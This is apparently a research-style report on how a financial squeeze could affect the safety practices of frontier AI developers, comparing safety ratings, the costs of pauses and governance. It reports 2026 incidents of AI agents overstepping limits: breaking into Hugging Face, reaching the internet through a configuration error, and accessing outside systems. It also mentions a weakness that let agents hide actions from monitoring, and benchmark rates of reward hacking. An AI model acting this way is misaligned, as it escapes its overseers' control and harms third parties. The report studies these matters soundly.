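Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, expects much greater concentration, with almost every AI market his firm tracks ending up with two companies. Scenario C could leave the United States with two frontier developers if Meta and Microsoft both chose not to compete. A longer slump or many mergers would be needed to leave only two across both countries combined.

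Leaving out the Chinese developers therefore reduces the number of survivors in Scenario C from about ten to at most four. Whether to leave them out depends on how close a model must be to the best to count as frontier. Kimi K3 came close to the leaders in July, but by October the newest Z.AI and MiniMax models were far behind. The American row is the better guide to who could build the world's most capable model, while the combined row is the better guide to who could build something similar some months later.

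## Does financial pressure make a developer less careful?

Financial pressure probably makes a developer somewhat less careful. In other industries, companies short of money have had more injuries and accidents, though the effect was usually modest. There are too few AI cases from 2026 to show the same pattern. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model just as it was trying to raise money. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, then later in the year it delayed a training run when it could easily afford to.

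### Injuries, airlines and nuclear plants

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government injury records for 2002–2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies, yielding 43,721 yearly records. They compared workplaces that had several years of data with themselves over time. When a company's debt rose by the equivalent of 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

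Debt and worker injuries might both be symptoms of bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8–12%, with the largest effects in companies with a lot of debt. They argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. However, when they compared each workplace with itself over time, injuries did not clearly vary with how much cash the company held, so we should be cautious about predicting a developer's carefulness from its runway.

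Airlines show a similar pattern. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. The estimate is imprecise, but it became stronger when she compared each airline with its own record, so the pattern probably isn't just due to some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety. The effect was largest for small airlines. She found no clear effect on accidents for the biggest, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or regulators watched them more closely.

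Lenders can add to the pressure. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more say over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting cost-cutting made workplaces more dangerous.

Two other studies suggest that pressure is worst when a target is just within reach. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that 133 US airlines, studied from 1990 to 2007, were safest when their results were far above or far below their goals. According to the public-health blog The Pump Handle, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that beat the forecasts comfortably or missed them completely.

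The main counterevidence comes from nuclear power. Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies, which earned money only from the electricity they sold. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions became less common at the sold reactors. Those reactors also produced more electricity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) estimated a 10% gain in operating efficiency, mainly from fewer and shorter outages. Hausman thinks safety and output improved for the same reason. An unsafe plant may have to shut down, which is very expensive for an owner who gets paid only when the plant runs.

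This finding is weaker than it first appears. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The new owners also weren't short of money, because a working reactor was very profitable at the time. Hausman herself warned that the owner of a plant close to permanent closure might skip repairs, and that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants.

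AI developers also have difficulty measuring what safety work achieves, since nobody can easily show what an extra month of testing prevented. If Rose's finding about size also applies to AI developers, a bad year should affect safety work less at Google than at a company that relies on investors.

We can't apply the numbers themselves to AI developers. Taken literally, Rose's estimate implies that a company with OpenAI's third-quarter losses would have almost three times as many accidents as one that broke even. But the margins of the airlines she studied typically differed by less than a tenth as much, so we can't know whether the pattern holds at such extremes. Injuries and airline accidents also happen often enough to count, whereas the worst AI accidents may be of a kind that has never happened, in which case a developer could neglect safety for years before anyone saw the result. And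 AI developers face no regulator as strict as the ones that inspect airlines and reactors.

### What a three-month pause costs

For an AI developer, the main drawback of caution is delay, because customers can't buy a new model until testing ends. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

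Suppose Anthropic stopped training new models for three months but kept selling its existing ones. The next model arrives three months late, sales stay flat for one quarter, and growth then resumes at its old rate. Over the year that begins with the flat quarter:

Lost revenue = quarterly revenue × ((1 + quarterly growth)⁴ − 1)

The pause would lose Anthropic about $18 billion in sales, given revenue of $17 billion a quarter and growth of 20% a quarter. Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, marketing and resellers' fees, so it would lose about $12 billion in cash. The table repeats the calculation, in billions of dollars, for other growth rates and for OpenAI, which had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and kept 43 cents of each dollar after direct costs in 2025.

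| Quarterly growth without a pause | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 12 | 5 |
| 30% | 21 | 8 |

At 20% growth, the pause would use about 5% of the money Anthropic should have at the end of 2026, and 5–7% of OpenAI's. These shares are closer than the two companies' finances would suggest, because OpenAI has less revenue to lose and keeps less of it. But Anthropic can go for years without new investors, while OpenAI expects to need more money by 2028 at the latest and would have to raise it with weaker sales. Both estimates are too low if customers switch to a competitor during the pause and don't come back.

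Take-or-pay contracts keep the computing bill the same with or without a pause, so they don't add to these costs, but they do remove the saving a pause would otherwise bring. If training, research and internal use took two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter, as they did in the first half of the year, they cost about $6.6 billion. If Anthropic could hand back that capacity for three months, it would recover more than half of the $12 billion.

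Anthropic can't hand most of its chips back, but it could put them to other uses. During a pause, it could move some work from expensive short-term computing to its idle training chips. It might also be able to rent some of them out, if its contracts allow it. Or its safety researchers could use them for experiments that normally have to compete with training for chips, though this would bring in no money.

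A funding squeeze would make a delay easier to afford in one way and harder in two others. Sales would grow more slowly, so a delay would lose the developer less revenue. But other developers would be cutting back too, so idle chips would be harder to rent out, and a company with little cash would find any given loss harder to bear.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the pause covered only some training runs, and Axios put its length at two weeks.

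OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether, and it restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety organisation, said they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

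In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised.

OpenAI made these September decisions while it was seeking $30 billion from investors, which gave it a good financial reason to keep training and release the model. But the pauses cost it relatively little. On the assumptions above, with growth of 20% a quarter, a two-week delay costs OpenAI about $0.7 billion, less than it burns in a week. Shelving a nearly finished model probably cost much more. OpenAI's sales then stalled, and a better model might have helped.

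The need for money could also have made OpenAI more careful. It was asking investors to trust it soon after its agents had attacked another company, and a second attack by a newly released model might have ended the funding round. The need for money could therefore explain both why OpenAI paused and why it wanted to resume quickly, so we can't infer much from either decision about how money affected its judgment.

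Since 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had much smaller reserves then and was still making an operating loss. It could have afforded a pause, but a long one would have been much riskier than it would be now. However, the new condition is about rivals and doesn't mention money, and a richer company facing the same competition might have made the same change.

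At the end of September, Anthropic's reserves were more than six times what they had been at the start of the year. The following month, Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale filing that it had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express (2026). It had also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models accessed outside computer systems without permission. On the same assumptions as before, a one-month delay would cost Anthropic about $4 billion, less than 2% of the money it should have at the end of the year.

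This sequence fits the idea that money makes caution easier, since Anthropic loosened its policy when it had much less and delayed training when it had more. But a company that cared only about profit might also have delayed training to protect its model weights, one of its most valuable assets, from theft. OpenAI had less money to spare and paused anyway. Most of the pauses at both companies came soon after a security failure, which explains them better than either company's finances do.

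### Customers and smaller training runs

Customers pay for reliability, which is one reason to expect developers to stay careful in a squeeze. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by how much they used Claude. A model that deletes a customer's files could therefore cost Anthropic sales within days, much as an unsafe reactor costs its owner money when it shuts down.

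But customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. The July attack, for example, harmed Hugging Face, which hadn't chosen to use OpenAI's agents. Customers can also be the ones causing harm. Those Anthropic found to be breaking its rules had brought in an estimated $1.7–2.3 billion from January to September. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so a company short of cash would have a reason to investigate slowly.

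Companies also cut safety when maintaining it would be more profitable. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an increase of one standard deviation in a company's injury rate was associated with a drop of about 6% in its value. Companies under financial pressure still let injuries rise, perhaps because they needed cash before spending on safety would have paid off.

A regulator could strengthen the incentive to avoid accidents by making them more expensive. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, partly about the safety and security of its products. Anthropic warned investors that this scrutiny could force it to change how it develops, tests or releases models, though a demand for information is much weaker than a nuclear regulator's power to shut down a reactor.

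A second reason a squeeze might do less harm than expected is that a developer with less money would train smaller models, or train them later. Less capable models can generally do less damage, so the total risk could fall even if the developer tested each model less carefully.

In a discussion of a possible AI crash, the writer Benjamin Todd pointed out that a cut in spending might take a couple of years to slow progress, because past investment has already paid for much of the computing due to arrive next. But the pressure to save money would start at once, so in the first year or two of a squeeze, developers could have more powerful computers to train on and less time and money for testing.

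### Does the share sale strengthen Anthropic's resolve?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. He said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that the money it had raised "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times.

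The November sales make caution easier to afford, but mainly in a long slump. The three-month pause in the example would have used about 9% of the cash Anthropic already had in September, so in good times it could have paid for a pause without selling any shares. In Scenario C, however, Anthropic would finish with about $129 billion, compared with about $24 billion without the November sales. With only $24 billion left and compute bills still rising, a pause that drove customers away could have put the company at risk.

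Whether Anthropic is more willing to pause is a separate question. Listing its shares brings some new pressure, since analysts now forecast its results every quarter, and Caskey and Ozel's findings suggest that companies are most likely to cut corners when they are close to meeting such forecasts. The co-founders hold a majority of the votes, which keeps impatient investors from removing them, but employees who are paid in shares may still care about the price.

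Amodei's promise to wait even if a close competitor kept going is also hard to reconcile with the policy Anthropic adopted in February, which would let it continue in that case. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also noted that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But he thought the filing understated how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because the company was trying to sound normal to investors.

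The training delay doesn't settle whether financial pressure makes a developer less careful, because it came before the share sale and cost Anthropic little relative to its reserves. Better evidence would be a decision to hold back a finished model for several months while sales were slowing and a competitor was releasing its own.

### Safety research that depends on AI shares

A fall in AI share prices would also hurt safety research outside the companies. METR and Redwood Research, which found the weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, are non-profits that rely largely on donations, and several of the field's large donors have much of their wealth in AI companies. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has been one of the largest donors and may still own shares in Meta. Anthropic's seven co-founders have made non-binding pledges to give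 away 80% of their shares eventually, according to Mint. They can sell or give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing without losing their say in the special share that controls the company. Nobody knows how much of this money would go to safety research.

Anthropic's first week of trading shows how quickly such gifts can lose value. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Six days later, its market value dipped below $1 trillion, or about $75 a share, counting only shares already issued. A gift of a million shares would have fallen from $111.5 million to about $75 million, a loss of about a third. A research group that relied on that gift for 60% of its budget would have to cut spending by about a fifth or find the money elsewhere.

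Outside researchers who lost funding would struggle to replace it, because other technology shares and cryptocurrencies would probably be falling too. Some potential donors might also decide that people who had warned about powerful AI had fallen for the same hype as investors. Researchers could therefore be short of money just as developers were under the most pressure to skip tests, when independent checks would be most useful.

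Some costs would fall for grant-funded safety groups. Developers cutting staff would release experienced researchers, and if computing rents fell, each grant dollar would pay for more experiments. Foundations can also draw on savings to keep their grants steady for a year or two. A donor who wants more protection can sell AI shares early and set the money aside for grants. But that donor would have less to give if AI companies kept growing, which is when safety research might be needed more.

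## Are the likely survivors more or less safety-minded?

The developers most likely to survive a long squeeze are, on average, about as safety-minded as today's five leading American ones. Scenario C would probably remove OpenAI, which has one of the better safety records, and xAI, which has the worst of the five, and their effects on the average would roughly cancel out. Losing Anthropic would lower the average most, but it is among the companies least likely to run out of money. These comparisons rest on ratings that mostly measure what companies publish, so they are only a rough guide to how the survivors would behave.

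### What the ratings measure

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside researchers graded nine companies in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered evidence from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as zero.

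*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored only the companies' safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It checked 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored a firm promise higher than a phrase like "may consider". AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks, but he last updated it in September 2025.

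The second column of scores below averages only two of the index's six areas, risk assessment and current harms. These areas cover the tests companies have run and how their models have performed, so they come closest to measuring what companies do. The averages are approximate because they use rounded letter grades.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | Testing and harms only | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch |
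|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.50 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.15 | 33% | 17% |
| Google | 2.01 | 2.15 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.35 | 16% | 3% |
| Microsoft | — | — | 18% | 3% |
| Amazon | — | — | 18% | — |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | 0.85 | No framework | — |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.85 | No framework | — |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.35 | No framework | 1% |

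No company scores well. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, and a company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each of SaferAI's criteria would score only 51%. Anthropic leads Google by 0.65 points overall but by only about 0.35 on testing and harms, so much of its lead comes from its documents and governance. OpenAI also leads Google overall, but not on testing and harms.

The ratings agree on the broad order, but they aren't independent. To grade frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence. It also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. An error in one rating could therefore show up in another.

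The raters also have their own interests. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, and most of its money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum. Companies earn credit in its index for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. However, the institute left the grading to outsiders, and Musk's gift clearly did not help xAI. SaferAI, which relies on donations, helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third in SaferAI's ranking.

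Both main ratings are also out of date. The index's evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents, and SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's framework that still contained its old pledge to pause. Neither rating can account for how well a company protects its model weights from theft. Mistral, which came last in the index, objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection would also apply to the Chinese developers, though releasing a model's weights doesn't stop a company from testing it first.

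### Promises, publication and outside tests

All seven American companies have a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese developers in the table does. Z.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never did. The index's reviewers gave Chinese companies some credit for working under Chinese regulation, but described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

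Having a safety framework doesn't mean that anyone can enforce it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google, apart from its executives, could stop a release. Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The four higher-rated developers had all weakened earlier promises to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable replacement in place.

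xAI offers the clearest example of a company ignoring its own document. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, although its framework promised to share test results. A draft of that framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and the final version, published a month later, left the limits out.

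Anthropic publishes the most about its models. It earned a B+ for sharing information, ahead of OpenAI and Google on B-, Meta on D+, and xAI, Z.AI and Alibaba on D. It publishes both the standing instructions it gives Claude and a description of how it wants Claude to behave. But it doesn't lead on every measure of openness. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote reports on their own models, while the Stanford researchers had to write the ones for Anthropic and xAI. Disclosures can also come late, as when Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card about three weeks after releasing the model to customers in March 2025.

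The index's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a C+ for risk assessment, but put OpenAI slightly ahead, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers. But OpenAI and Google paid some of their testers, which gives those testers a reason to soften their criticism. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. One reviewer faulted Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

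Outside checks have become stricter since June, partly because the government has insisted. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). In June the government had also barred Anthropic for about two and a half weeks from giving foreigners access to Mythos, its most powerful model. Anthropic now has outside evaluators working inside the company, and OpenAI has said it will allow "at least some form" of the same arrangement, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. The White House wants every frontier developer to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

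These requirements could narrow the differences between the survivors. A developer that has never cared much about outside testing would still have to accept an auditor, though it could choose a lenient one unless the government set a standard.

### What went wrong in 2026

The most serious known cases of models acting without permission in 2026 involved the two highest-rated developers. OpenAI's cases were the July attack on Hugging Face and the September internet breach, and four of Anthropic's models accessed outside computer systems. The index's reviewers also recorded an agent acting without permission at Alibaba, and judged that the company had handled it properly.

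These cases don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most careless developers. They had some of the most capable models, which are better at breaking into things, and they were looking for this kind of behaviour. A developer that barely monitors its agents might have had similar incidents without noticing. Both companies also disclosed a good deal. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems and publish what they found wrong. Anthropic described its incidents in its share-sale filing, though partly for legal reasons, since investors can sue a company that hides an important risk.

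The incidents still count against both companies. The index's reviewers had complained that developers rarely examined the risks of models they were using internally, and OpenAI's September incident was a failure of that kind. Even a developer that tests a model thoroughly before selling it can lose control of it during earlier internal use.

At other companies, the best-documented harms came from products the public was already using. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. They marked Meta down over children's safety, an issue that had led to a $375 million jury finding, and noted lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over users' suicides. Ordinary testing could have prevented some of these harms, so they are better evidence of a company's day-to-day care than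 a novel failure in a research laboratory is.

The index also does not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out. A better source for that is a tracker that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December, which covers 17 tests of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for the test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's two leading models 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

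Google did much better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, so its poor score on reward hacking may be weak evidence about Google's best models. Open-weight models from Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst reward hackers.

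Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings. But its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee, so someone with no tie to OpenAI should repeat the tests before anyone relies heavily on OpenAI's first place. The gap between Grok and the leaders is too wide for Kolter's tie to OpenAI to explain, and it matches xAI's poor ratings elsewhere.

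### What the leaders say about slowing down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has the most detailed public position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He wants a law with five main parts:

- risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally
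- independent tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
- outside evaluators with access like an employee's
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- safety standards that a developer must meet before it goes further.

Anthropic's CEO still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Critics in that article, including Representative Greg Casar, think his slowdown plan is too weak and want to ban superintelligence outright.

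Anthropic is already doing some of this, though less than its chief executive wants the law to require. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period in his proposal. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Dozens of its technical staff have switched to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

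Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody should leave such decisions to Amodei, whose company was ahead at the time. A leader does have less to fear from an industry-wide slowdown than a company trying to catch up does. But that gives Anthropic no selfish reason to delay its own training while its competitors continue, so the delay is better evidence of its intentions than Amodei's essay is.

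OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. OpenAI has since taken some practical steps, including the outside evaluators and a published measure of how its basic models have improved over time, which could help others judge the pace of progress. Musk's support is harder to believe, given xAI's record.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. His offer, like those from Anthropic and OpenAI, depends on companies in several countries stopping together. The Future of Life Institute notes that none of the three companies has defined what would trigger a pause or end one. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape human control. In his 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Mark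 Zuckerberg promised to be careful about new risks but did not offer to slow down. In recent remarks to investors, Amazon's Andy Jassy has mostly talked about building more.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

A leader's views matter more when nobody can overrule them. The table shows where that power lies.

| Company | Who can overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of the votes |
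| Meta | Nobody, because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Nobody, because Musk holds about 82% of the votes |
| OpenAI | The board of its non-profit foundation |
| Anthropic | Its co-founders for now, and later a trust |
| Microsoft and Amazon | A board that ordinary shareholders elect |

OpenAI has the strongest formal safety check. Its foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit on safety questions. But when the agreements took effect, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, including Altman. The foundation's power is also hard to use. After Altman was dismissed in November 2023, the staff revolted and he was back within five days.

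Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would look beyond profit, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But Mowshowitz concluded from the share-sale filing that the founders can run Anthropic indefinitely through a special share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust will take charge once enough founders have left. He considers its members well suited to corporate governance but doesn't see it as an AI safety body. Anthropic's caution therefore depends largely on its seven founders and on whether they keep agreeing with one another.

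Page and Brin could stop Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from releasing a dangerous model, but they could also push him to go faster. In February 2025 Brin urged Gemini staff to work about 60 hours a week because "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot".

Shareholder control at Microsoft and Amazon protects the public only when caution also helps the share price. Investors might demand more testing after an expensive accident, but during a funding squeeze they would be more likely to demand savings. Founder control removes that pressure but doesn't guarantee more caution. It allows Anthropic's founders to resist impatient investors, but also allows Musk to ignore concerns about Grok.

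### Do large companies have more reason to be careful?

One view is that AI would be safer if large, established companies developed it. An accident could damage Google's advertising business or Microsoft's sales of software to governments, so these companies have more to lose than a start-up. They can afford a delay, and Rose's airline study found that a financially bad year had no clear effect on accidents at the biggest carriers. Established companies also have decades of experience following rules.

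If that experience carried over to frontier AI, it should show up in how the companies organise decisions about risk. Stelling and colleagues scored this separately, on criteria such as clear responsibility, internal audits and board oversight. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 24%, Amazon 22%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google 11%. Large companies may have good procedures that they left out of their frameworks, but they had the same chance as the labs to describe them.

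Meta is the main counterexample to the claim that having more to lose makes a company careful. It is very profitable, and harm to teenagers has already cost it a huge legal settlement, yet its safety grade is well below those of the specialist labs. xAI also weakens the claim. It joined SpaceX, a much larger company, in February 2026, and its grade in the index then fell from a D to an F. The merger doesn't explain the whole decline, because the scandal over sexualised images began earlier, but access to SpaceX's money evidently didn't make xAI more careful. For the first time, xAI also didn't answer the institute's questionnaire.

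The opposite view is that safety was a founding purpose only at some labs, and that the others would do less about safety without those labs. Safety was a founding purpose at all three of the top companies in the index. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, OpenAI began with a promise to make AI benefit everyone, and DeepMind's founders were worrying about dangerous AI before Google bought their company in 2014. Google's fairly good record may therefore owe as much to DeepMind's origins as to Google's size. But a founder's concern isn't enough to ensure a good record. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and helped found OpenAI because of that concern, yet xAI came last among the American developers.

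The second half of the claim, about pressure on competitors, is harder to test. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in that practice once a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that a company could set a good example from second place, without racing to build the most powerful model.

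The history of safety frameworks is consistent with some pressure of this kind. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google published one in May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025. By then these last three had also promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would publish, so their competitors' example doesn't fully explain why they did.

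Some safety practices exist at only one or two companies. In SaferAI's review, only Anthropic described a post resembling an executive risk officer, a senior manager who watches for danger. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. If both companies disappeared, the others could more easily claim that these practices were impractical, because no company would be following them.

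Bad examples can spread in the same way. One of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's decision to weaken its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That gives Anthropic too much of the blame, because OpenAI had given itself permission ten months earlier, in April 2025, to relax its requirements in response to a competitor.

The evidence mildly favours the second view. The specialist labs do better than Meta, Microsoft and Amazon on every rating that covers them, and they have introduced practices that others later adopted. Google is the exception among the large companies, and it matters by far the most here because it is the most likely of all the developers to survive.

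### What if OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic dropped out?

The next table shows the average scores for the five leading American developers, recalculated after different departures. The last row applies only to SaferAI's rating because the index doesn't cover Microsoft.

| Developers left | Future of Life Institute, overall | Testing and harms only | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.78 | 1.63 | 24.8% |
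| Without OpenAI | 1.66 | 1.50 | 22.8% |
| Without xAI | 2.07 | 1.95 | 27.0% |
| Without Anthropic | 1.57 | 1.41 | 22.5% |
| Without OpenAI and xAI | 2.00 | 1.88 | 25.0% |
| Only Google and Anthropic | 2.34 | 2.33 | 27.0% |
| Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft | — | — | 23.3% |

In Scenario C, the most likely result is that OpenAI and xAI both drop out. That would raise the index's average score by about 0.2 points and hardly change SaferAI's average. If Microsoft then took over OpenAI's work, SaferAI's average would be slightly below today's. Microsoft would need to score about 1.15, roughly a D, to keep the index's average where it is now.

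That replacement matters more than you would expect from the small change in the average. Microsoft would continue the work with OpenAI's own models, but under a framework that scored 18% instead of OpenAI's 33%. It would probably also hire many of OpenAI's safety researchers, who might persuade it to adopt stricter rules, though it would have no obligation to do so.

The summer's incidents could change how much OpenAI's departure matters. Losing OpenAI would lower the average score unless its own score first fell from 2.28 to about 1.66, the average of the other four. The incidents alone seem unlikely to cause a fall that large, since OpenAI also improved its outside testing afterwards. For Anthropic's departure not to lower the average, its score would have to fall by more than a full grade, from 2.66 to about 1.57.

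Adding Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek lowers the starting average to 1.39. It would stay almost the same, at 1.37, if those three survived while OpenAI and xAI didn't.

An average also treats all developers as equally important, which they aren't. If OpenAI failed and all its customers moved to Anthropic, they would be using models from a higher-scoring developer. Google's score is a little lower than OpenAI's, and Meta's is nearly a full point lower. Most customers would choose a new developer based on price and quality.

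If a single careless developer could cause a disaster, the lowest score would matter more than the average. Losing xAI would raise the lowest American score from 0.65 to Meta's 1.32, while losing OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't change it. Worldwide, the lowest score among the developers counted here would still be DeepSeek's 0.47, and DeepSeek has enough money to survive most squeezes.

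## Would fewer developers race less?

Fewer developers would probably race a little less, but which ones drop out matters much more than how many. In the best-known model of an AI race, the leader can be careful and stay ahead only if its closest rival is well behind. That rival's exit would therefore help far more than the exit of companies at the back. A smaller field would also mean fewer chances for somebody to build a disastrous system, but more power for the companies that remained. This assumes that each developer decides alone, without any agreement to slow down.

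### A model of the race

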